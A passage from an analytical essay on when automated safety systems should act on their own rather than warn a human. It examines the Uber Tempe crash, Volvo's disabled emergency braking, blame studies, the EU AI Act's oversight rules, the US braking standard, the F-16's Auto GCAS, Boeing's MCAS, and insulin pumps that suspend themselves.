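The XC90 came with a monitor that had authority to act, Volvo's City Safety system, which warned the driver of an imminent collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or bicyclist and braked if the driver did not respond. The system was active when a person drove the test car but was switched off whenever Uber's software took over.

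The reason Volvo and Uber both gave investigators was incompatibility between the two systems, not false alarms. Their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals, and the car's brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, changing her walking speed and crossing angle. City Safety warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before. Uber's alert had sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave the pedestrian time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

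Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system's stated limit for avoiding or lessening collisions with pedestrians was also 43 mph, about the speed the car was going. But the British testing organisation Thatcham Research got a similar result on a closed track, using the same model at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. The factory-fitted braking would therefore probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

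Both technical obstacles were also solvable. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which braking command should take priority.

### Cause, charges and settlement

The board judged that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

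Listing one person under "cause" and a company under "contributing" looks like a ranking of blame, although the NTSB does not assign legal fault and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Green, in the essay *Death By Uber 4*, finds the choice inexplicable, since the board's own analysis treats the loss of vigilance after dozens of uneventful trips as expected. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", and described Uber's removal of the second employee as complacency too.

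Prosecutors pursued a criminal case only against the operator. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. On 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Polk sent the case back to Maricopa County for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the operator should have been able to see, because the video probably did not show the events accurately.

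Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023 (Newsday, 2023), and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, the prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyers argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. They also said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on her company phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had told the board's investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no activity at that time.

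Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Fortune (2018) pointed out that the settlement avoided a civil case that could have set a precedent on liability for self-driving cars. A manager deciding whether to let a similar monitor brake could therefore learn from the case that an operator might face prison for failing to intervene, but not what a company would owe for designing a car that delayed braking.

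### The operator as a moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect its occupants. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to blame. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take most of the moral and legal responsibility despite having had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. The designers and managers who limited the operator's control are further from the accident and attract less attention.

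One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generators, and managers had put off repairs to a part that kept clogging. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s, which gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed no dose. The technicians could not have known, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

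Much of the Tempe case fits Elish's description. News sites repeatedly played the footage of the operator looking down, and within days the Tempe police chief said Uber "would likely not be at fault". Prosecutors charged only the operator. But the car had given her no useful warning, people are poor at watching for rare failures, and Uber had made her job harder by removing her colleague.

The fit is weaker on control. The operators at Three Mile Island were watching their instruments and misread a confusing situation. In Tempe, the operator could have stopped the car with an ordinary brake pedal if she had been looking at the road, and she knew she was not allowed to use her phone. The blame she took also did not fully protect the technology. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and closed its Tempe operation, and the board criticised the company at length.

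One can hold the operator responsible and still think the outcome was lopsided. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, as would Volvo's brakes or software that kept track of where Herzberg had been. Uber was responsible for three of the safeguards that failed or were missing, counting the second employee, but none of those three involved a person breaking a clear rule at the moment of the crash. It is much easier to prosecute an operator with a phone than a team of engineers for a design decision made months earlier.

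Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. It also relies on a few famous accidents, which cannot show how often people blame the operator too much. Experiments can test this more directly.

### How people divide blame between driver and car

Awad, Levine and their co-authors (2020) asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car with shared control had a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each party's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

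There were two kinds of crash. In a missed intervention, the main driver stayed on a course that would kill the pedestrian and the backup did nothing. In a bad intervention, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian.

Both drivers are at fault in a missed intervention, and participants blamed the human more. The difference was about 17 points in the first study, with 786 people, and also in the second, with 382. It came from leniency towards the machine when a human was in the car, as these average ratings of the machine's blame for missed interventions show:

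| Who was in control | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine only | 68.0 | 75.6 |
| Machine drives, human is the backup | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Human drives, machine is the backup | 53.4 | 48.5 |

The second row corresponds to the Tempe crash. Adding a human backup reduced the machine's blame by 11 points in the first study and 16 in the second, even though the machine made the same mistake. This supports Elish's idea that a human operator absorbs blame. The experiment also avoids a difficulty in the real case, where the human backup had a television show playing.

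The size of the effect is uncertain. In two later studies, the human received more blame than the machine by 10.7 points among 375 people, but by only 2.6 points in the largest study, which had 2,000. The participants also only read short descriptions. They did not hear evidence or lawyers' arguments, and they did not set damages.

### Are wrong interventions punished more?

If people blame an organisation more for causing harm than for failing to prevent it, the organisation has another reason to keep a monitor from acting. The ratings initially seem to show that people do. The models Awad and Levine fitted to their data imply blame ratings of about 83 in the first study and 79 in the second for a machine that swerved into a pedestrian. A backup machine that failed to correct a human driver scored 53.4 and 48.5.

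But the machine that swerved was also the only party to make a mistake, while the machine that did nothing shared the fault with a human. When a fully automated car in the second study failed to avoid a pedestrian, with nobody to share the blame, it scored 75.6, close to the 79 for swerving. The machine that did nothing therefore seems to have been blamed less mostly because a human had also made a mistake. The ratings don't point to algorithm aversion either, since people blamed humans and machines about equally for bad interventions.

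The difference is also too small to explain why a manufacturer would refuse to let a backup system brake. Suppose a company wants only to minimise its total blame, with each death weighted by these ratings. A death its system causes is then about 1.6 times as bad for the company as one the system fails to prevent, so the company should let the system act if it prevents at least two deaths for every one it causes.

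Real companies receive blame in different proportions. If a car without automatic braking hits someone, the public and the courts will usually blame the driver first, and the manufacturer's share may be close to zero. When a system wrongly intervenes and kills someone, they blame the manufacturer, as they did Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. These differences could make the real ratio far higher than 1.6, but experiments with hypothetical crashes can't measure them.

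A study of medical liability looked at the person who receives the warning. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used an AI system and whether that system had found the problem. These are the approximate shares of jurors who sided with the patient:

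| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |

Rejecting a correct alert counted against the radiologist. The radiologist got little protection when the AI made the same mistake, and the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. A hospital that introduces a monitor at the "warn" step may therefore increase its doctors' legal risk without changing its own authority over the decision.

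Doctors might respond by following every alert to be safe, and their review would then only add delay. The experiment cannot show how strong this tendency would be, because it did not include a radiologist who follows a false alert and orders a harmful procedure.

Some of the jurors also learned how often the AI's results were wrong, and in some comparisons this made them more lenient, probably because ignoring an alert is much easier to excuse if only one alert in a hundred is correct. A hospital or company that measures the positive predictive value of its alerts could use the figure to defend a reviewer who reasonably dismissed one.

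### Rules for human oversight

If juries blame the machine less whenever a human shares the fault, lawsuits may put too little pressure on manufacturers to make it safer. Awad and Levine conclude that national safety rules may be needed instead.

In 2018, Arizona required companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement that certain safety conditions were met, such as the car being able to come to a safe stop if the system failed. Companies with a person in the car were exempt, so Uber submitted nothing, although the NTSB found that its operator was a much weaker safeguard than the exemption assumed. The board recommended that Arizona require every company to explain in advance how it would deal with inattentive operators, and have experts review the plans.

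California required companies to report how often their systems handed control back to a person. The board cites a criticism that this could encourage companies to reduce handovers by keeping the system in control for longer in doubtful situations. Requiring companies to report the number of alerts can have the same effect on any monitor, since the easiest way to report fewer is to raise the threshold for issuing one.

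Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more general. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is going wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. For certain systems that identify people from a distance, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

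These requirements do not yet apply. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle regulation, so Article 14 would not have governed Uber's tests directly.

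The Tempe crash is still a useful test of what the article requires. Uber's operator had at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations, and she could take control at any time by steering, braking or pressing a red knob. Uber could have cited this as evidence of human oversight. A regulator who took the word "effectively" seriously would also have asked how often operators were looking at the road, and why the car didn't alert them when it detected an emergency.

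Article 14 does not forbid a monitor from acting. A system that brakes first and lets the driver override it could satisfy the article, as could one that only recommends braking. The article requires that a person be able to stop a wrong intervention, but it does much less about a danger the monitor detects and the person misses.

### A rule that requires the monitor to act

US regulators have decided that the monitor should brake. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks. A car must warn the driver and then brake by itself if a collision is imminent. The requirement covers pedestrians at speeds up to about 45 mph, and the tests include pedestrians in the dark. The Tempe car was travelling at 43 mph at night when its software recognised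 the emergency.

The standard also includes two tests for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, which can reflect radar as an obstacle would. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds braking of 0.25 g or more in either test, so slight unnecessary braking is allowed.

Two tests cannot establish how often a car will brake without cause in ordinary traffic. Suppose false hard braking happens once in 100,000 miles. A driver who covers 10,000 miles a year would experience it about once a decade, but a fleet of 10 million such cars would produce about a million cases a year. A few passes over a steel plate would almost certainly miss a fault that rare. Regulators would have to find it through complaints and crash reports after the cars were on the road.

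Even so, the rule changes the incentives that Uber faced. A manufacturer that leaves out automatic braking breaks the law, whether or not a driver is watching. Because competitors must install it too, no company has to justify being the only one to take the risk of installing it.

The 2024 rule gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The group supports automatic braking but objects to the rule's performance requirements, which include stopping from speeds of up to 62 mph without hitting the vehicle ahead. It argues that cars would have to brake earlier than other drivers expect, which would cause more rear-end collisions.

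## Aircraft systems that overrule the pilot

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. Engineers working on it in the 1990s worried that it would act too early, as carmakers who object to the braking standard do about automatic braking. Auto GCAS has saved about a dozen pilots since 2014. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner also had a system that could overrule pilots, called MCAS. Because of faulty sensor readings, MCAS pushed the noses of two aircraft down, and 346 people died.

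### Why warnings were not enough

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are concentrating on a target, have lost their sense of which way is up, or have passed out in a tight turn that drains blood from the brain. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, such crashes account for 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

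The Air Force first used warnings to try to prent ground collisions. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) explain in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that a warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react. Warnings that early were often unnecessary, so pilots learned to ignore them. Other pilots missed the warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. These pilots were in danger because they had not noticed the problem, whereas air traffic controllers have often already acted when a conflict alert sounds. Extra training did not prevent the crashes, and flying experience made no difference to the crash rate.

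*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) explains why better warnings would not have solved the problem. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The results suggested that pilots would consider an automatic pull-up a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. But even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least two seconds to respond reliably to a warning, so any warning early enough to be useful will sometimes annoy a pilot who was about to pull up anyway. An automatic recovery can start later because it doesn't have to wait for the pilot to respond.

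### How the system works

Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and then pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a stored digital map of the terrain. It usually scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead of the aircraft, which bends in the direction of any turn. In a steep dive it scans an octagon instead, because the aircraft could pull out in any direction.

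The system divides the scanned area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each. This gives a side-view profile of the ground ahead. As long as the predicted recovery path stays above that profile, there is still time to recover and the system does nothing. When the path touches the profile, the system carries out the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

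The prediction is never exact, so the designers added a safety margin for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the calculated recovery. The margin could not exceed 1.5 seconds in total. With less accurate data, they would have had to start recoveries either too early for the pilots or, in some cases, too late to save them.

Waiting also makes it more likely that an intervention is necessary. Suppose pilots dive towards the ground 10,000 times, and in one of those dives the pilot is unconscious. If 5% of the conscious pilots have not begun to pull up two seconds before the last moment, a warning at that point will sound about 500 times for pilots who don't need it and once for the one who does. If only one conscious pilot in 10,000 waits until the last moment, an automatic recovery at that point will be unnecessary about half the time. In the earlier inequality, p has risen from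 0.2% to 50%, and r has fallen to zero because no pilot can respond to a warning with no time left. Acting automatically is then worthwhile if a crash is worse than an unnecessary pull-up.

Waiting until the last moment works only if the action is still effective then. Uber's software also waited before braking in Tempe, but by the time the wait ended, the car could no longer stop. A fighter can wait that long because it climbs very steeply. Transport and light aircraft cannot climb that steeply, so according to FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, versions for them need at least three escape routes: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn.

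### Why preventing collisions came last

Griffin and colleagues list the system's three main requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

If preventing a collision might conflict with either of the first two, the system stays inactive. Separate software checks that the system's components are working and can block a recovery if, for example, the navigation data looks unreliable. The designers therefore accepted some misses to reduce wrong interventions. They expected the system to prevent about 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before.

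Ranking crash prevention last among Auto GCAS's priorities makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose a cautious version prevents 98% of crashes while it is on, and pilots leave it on for 95% of their flights. It will prevent about 93% of crashes overall. A version that intervenes more readily might prevent every crash while it is on, but if it annoys pilots so much that they switch it off half the time, it will prevent only 50%. Pilots can also override an individual recovery if they are conscious.

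### Thirty years of development

Engineers began developing the system in 1984 as a safety backup for a research F-16 that was testing automated attack manoeuvres. The first version used a radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly below, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. By 1992 the team had replaced the altimeter with a digital terrain map. The Air Force ran out of money for the project in 1996, but the team continued with support from Sweden. A version that worked throughout the F-16's range of speeds and manoeuvres flew in 1998, but the new hardware the fleet needed to run it cost too much.

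Upgrades to the F-16 between 2000 and 2005 removed this obstacle. In 2003 the US defense secretary ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. A study for the Defense Department then found that the rate of crashes into terrain had not changed despite numerous warning systems, and concluded that fighter units could meet the target only with Auto GCAS. By autumn 2010 the test team had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for most Air Force fighters. If those tests resembled real emergencies, the system probably fails less than about once in 560 recoveries.

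Attitudes also slowed the adoption of Auto GCAS. Koltai, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots for *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. The pilots described a belief among some decision-makers that good pilots don't crash. Several said the system would help their colleagues but that they did not need it themselves. Combat equipment tended to get money before safety equipment, so supporters of the system presented it as both.

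### Counting the saves

The best-known rescue took place in Arizona in 2016. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes how a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, more than three miles above the desert. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student woke during the recovery and pulled up harder.

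Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so the counts may differ because one is older.

The F-22 also has a version of the system, but sources disagree about how many crashes it has prevented. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves, in 2016, 2020 and 2021, while Lockheed Martin counts only the 2020 one. In 2016, the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft manually. The F-22's version also uses a minimum altitude that the pilot chooses instead of a changing terrain profile, so an activation does not necessarily mean that the aircraft was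 about to crash.

The F-16 saves are more convincing than most claims that a monitor has prevented harm, because anyone who watches a recording of an unconscious pilot diving towards the desert can tell that the plane would otherwise have crashed.

### How pilots came to trust it

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a presentation on aviation safety, describes pilots' initial "fierce resistance" to Auto GCAS. But most of the test pilots Koltai and colleagues interviewed, all of whom had flown with it, were comfortable with the "act and report" step, in which a system does the whole job and tells the pilot afterwards.

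Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that these pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests and its use of the recovery they had learned in training. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display helped too, because they move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point of recovery and so show when the system is about to act.

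Test pilots had helped to develop the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledged that this might have made them more favourable. A later study followed ordinary F-16 pilots for three years. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the results:

| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Pilots who had experienced an activation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | about 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
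| 2 | 100 | 131 | about 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | about 34% | Very high |

In its first year Auto-GCAS had many errors, few pilots understood it well, and some units flew with it switched off. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that pilots tended to attribute faults to the hardware, which may have protected the system's reputation. Lyons describes the video of the Arizona rescue as the tipping point. Pilots also practised with a related function that performs the recovery on request, so the manoeuvre was familiar before they needed it in an emergency.

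In the forecasting experiments described earlier, people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err. These pilots saw errors too, but they also saw rescues, and engineers used their complaints to improve the system. But the number of participants fell each year, so some of the rise in trust could be due to which pilots stayed in the study. Fighter pilots might also react differently to a system that prevented only minor accidents.

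Pilots can trust Auto GCAS too much. Three of the 15 test pilots said it would change how they flew, and one already felt more comfortable flying low. Some worried that pilots would use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they could go. By the third year of the field study, pilots were using them in training and operations for strafing, which means firing at ground targets from low altitude. If pilots take more risks because they have the system, the count of saves will overstate how many deaths it prevents.

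The US Navy relied on warnings alone for longer. Its Super Hornet fighters already alert pilots to terrain, but The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) quotes a budget request saying that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal accidents over two decades. The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the Navy now plans to install Auto GCAS on these aircraft.

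### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose is high, the engines tend to lift it further, which makes the control column feel lighter than in the older model. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

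MCAS depended on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The 737 has a sensor for this on each side of the nose, but the original MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read too high while the pilot was flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS would push the nose down unnecessarily.

MCAS could also activate repeatedly, moving the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control column, but if the false reading continued, MCAS activated again five seconds after they released the switches. There was no effective limit on the total movement, and after a few uncorrected activations the pilots might no longer be able to hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

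Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the approval of the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Boeing reasoned that pilots could treat any unwanted stabiliser movement as an emergency they already knew how to handle, by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

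On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The false reading triggered MCAS, an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They cut power to the motor that MCAS used to move the stabilizer and landed safely, with the help of an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

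Boeing and the FAA then told airlines how to respond. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX soon after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots cut power to the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

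The NTSB later found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to unwanted stabiliser movement without simulating the sensor fault that could cause it. In both accidents the false reading also set off other alarms, including a violently shaking control column. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while several alarms were going off, some of them false.

### The redesign

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019. The FAA (2020) identified three faults in MCAS itself: its dependence on a single sensor, its repeated commands, and its power over the stabiliser. Boeing's *737 Updates* explains that the redesigned MCAS compares both sensors before it activates, activates only once, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counteract with the control column alone.

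If the sensors disagree, MCAS switches off. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out that pilots do not need MCAS to fly the aircraft, so losing it does little harm. Suppose each sensor gives a false, dangerously high reading on one flight in 100,000. If MCAS used one sensor, a fleet making a million flights a year would have about ten wrong activations a year. If both sensors had to give the same false reading, and their faults were independent, there would be about one every 10,000 years, but MCAS would be unavailable on about 20 flights a year.

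Treating the two sensors' failures as independent is a strong assumption, because the same maintenance error could affect both. With only two sensors, the software also can't identify which one is wrong when they disagree. It can stop when that happens, so this weakness is less serious than it would be in a system that had to keep working.

The FAA also required new pilot training and a cockpit alert for sensor disagreement before it let the aircraft return to service in November 2020. FLYING reports that the agency's administrator had "100 percent confidence" in the aircraft, while victims' families remained critical of the review.

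### What differed

| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before acting | Predicted path and terrain map, with checks on its own data | One sensor | Two sensors that must agree |
| Limit on the action | Stops when the aircraft is clear | Could repeat without an effective total limit | One activation that the pilot can counteract |
| Pilot's override | Override or switch off | Switches on the column, or cut power to the motor | The control column is enough |
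| Testing | 1,670 automatic recoveries in flight | No simulation of the sensor fault with its other alarms | Review by regulators before return to service |
| What users knew | Training, and a display of when it will act | Not in the manual before the first crash | Described to pilots, with required training |

Comparing the two sensors would probably have prevented both the Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes, because only one sensor was faulty in each. Limiting what MCAS could do might also have been enough, since Leeham News judges that small changes to the system would have made a wrong activation harmless. Telling pilots about the fault was less effective, as the Ethiopian crew had instructions that the Lion Air crew lacked and still could not regain control.

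Pilots could override both systems in principle. But a Lion Air pilot had to work out what was moving the stabiliser and then know that only cutting its power would stop it permanently. An override is much less useful if the pilot must first diagnose the problem correctly within seconds. After the redesign, the pilot's natural reaction of pulling back on the column was enough.

Mistaken interventions by MCAS were also much more dangerous than those by Auto GCAS. An unnecessary Auto GCAS recovery usually means a few seconds of unwanted climbing, although some units switched the system off for formation flying, where a sudden pull-up could endanger other aircraft. MCAS pushed aircraft down, sometimes close to the ground, to improve how they handled. A system needs near-certain evidence before it acts if a wrong intervention can destroy an airliner and a correct one brings only a modest benefit.

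These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of any single feature. An F-16 carries one or two people, who can eject, while an airliner may carry nearly 200, who can't. Auto GCAS takes over from a pilot who is failing to avoid the ground, whereas MCAS could overrule one who was flying safely. Engineers also spent three decades developing Auto GCAS before it entered service.

The organisations had different incentives too. The Air Force owned the aircraft and employed the pilots that Auto GCAS would save, so it gained directly if the system worked. Boeing was selling to airlines that wanted to avoid expensive retraining. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the 737 MAX. Describing MCAS as an important new system would have made that training harder to avoid.

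## Insulin pumps and implanted defibrillators that act on their own readings

An automatic insulin pump or implanted defibrillator helps the patient if it is right and harms the same patient if it is wrong. The inequality for choosing between acting and asking assumes that one party bears both kinds of loss, which is closer to true of these devices than it was of Boeing's airliners or Uber's test cars. Patients also often can't respond to a warning because they are asleep when their blood glucose falls or unconscious from cardiac arrest.

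### Alarms that don't wake people

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they inject it or wear a pump that delivers it through the skin. Too much insulin can push glucose low enough to cause a seizure or coma. A continuous glucose monitor measures glucose with a sensor under the skin and sounds an alarm if the level is too low or too high.

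*Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* cites a 2010 study that found low glucose on 8.5% of nights, for an average of 81 minutes. Patients and their families did not notice almost half of the episodes.

In *Duration of nocturnal hypoglycemia before seizures* (2008), Buckingham, Wilson and colleagues describe four children and teenagers who had seizures at night while wearing glucose sensors. Their glucose had been low for two and a quarter to four hours before the seizures, which was plenty of time to intervene. Only one, a 17-year-old girl, had a sensor with an alarm. It sounded for two and a quarter hours without waking her. The alarm came from the pump at her waist, and her parents could not hear it even in her room until they pulled back her comforter.

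In an earlier study, members of the same group filmed sleeping children and found that the children woke to only 29% of individual alarms. Repeated alarms did wake them in all 11 episodes when their glucose was at or near a dangerous level. Buckingham and colleagues therefore recommended a stronger warning, using a bedside device that would turn on a light and also sound the alarm in the parents' bedroom.

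A louder alarm works only if someone responds to it. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a quarter of parents in one survey admitted not responding when the alarm went off repeatedly. In *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts* (Everett, Shaw and colleagues, 2026), 31% of the 838 US adults surveyed often or always ignored their devices' alarms. Some night-time alarms are false because lying on the glucose sensor lowers its reading.

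### A pump that stops by itself

A pump with a threshold-suspend feature stops delivering insulin when the sensor reading falls to a preset level, without waiting for the wearer's approval. It resumes delivery within two hours. Medtronic had sold such a pump outside the United States since 2009, but US regulators were still reviewing the feature in mid-2013, when Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues published the ASPIRE In-Home trial in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (2013).

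The trial enrolled 247 people aged 16 to 70 with type 1 diabetes who had had at least two episodes of low glucose at night during a two-week trial run. The researchers randomly assigned 121 to a pump with the automatic stop and 126 to a similar pump without it, and both groups wore the same type of sensor for three months. The automatic stop was on from 10 pm to 8 am, and its threshold was usually 70 mg/dl, the bottom of the normal target range. An episode counted if glucose stayed at or below 65 mg/dl for more than 20 minutes and the person did nothing to the pump.

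| Night-time result | With automatic stop | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Low-glucose episodes per person per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average size of an episode (depth × duration, in mg/dl × minutes) | 980 | 1,568 |
| Sensor readings below 70 mg/dl | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Sensor readings below 50 mg/dl | 1.2% | 2.8% |

The automatic stop prevented about a third of the episodes and made the remaining ones smaller. The deepest lows decreased the most. Average glucose over the three months, estimated from a blood test, was almost unchanged in both groups, so the automatic stop reduced lows without generally raising glucose.

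Four people had a severe episode, meaning a coma, a seizure or a need for medical help, and all four were in the group without the automatic stop. If the stop made no difference, all four would still be in that group about 7% of the time, so the trial is much better evidence about ordinary lows than about emergencies. Medtronic paid for the trial, and its staff helped analyse the data. The sensors that triggered the stops also measured the results, and the participants knew which pump they had. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* summarises a separate Australian trial with 95 people, in which moderate and severe episodes over six months were about 3.6 times as frequent without the automatic stop.

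### Why stopping was an easy power to grant

A two-hour stop withholds very little insulin. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* describes early home trials of automated pumps, in which participants on their usual settings received about 6 units between midnight and 8 am and about 39 units over the whole day. At the overnight rate, a two-hour stop withholds about 1.5 units, or 4% of the daily dose. If the stop was a mistake, the wearer can take extra insulin as glucose rises over the next few hours, but can't remove insulin that the pump has already delivered.

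A long interruption in insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. No one in ASPIRE In-Home developed it. Bergenstal and colleagues analysed 1,438 night-time stops that lasted the full two hours. Glucose averaged 93 mg/dl at the end of the stop and 169 mg/dl two hours later, when 26% of readings were above 200 mg/dl, which is too high but not an emergency. The researchers did not know who had eaten in the meantime.

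Automatically stopping insulin does little harm when it is a mistake, but it is also a weak treatment for low blood sugar. A third of those readings were still below 70 mg/dl after two hours without new insulin, because the insulin already under the skin kept working.

Most stops were much shorter. The median was 12 minutes at night and under 90 seconds across day and night combined, presumably because people who were awake noticed the stop and restarted the pump. The pump stayed off for the full time allowed mainly when nobody responded.

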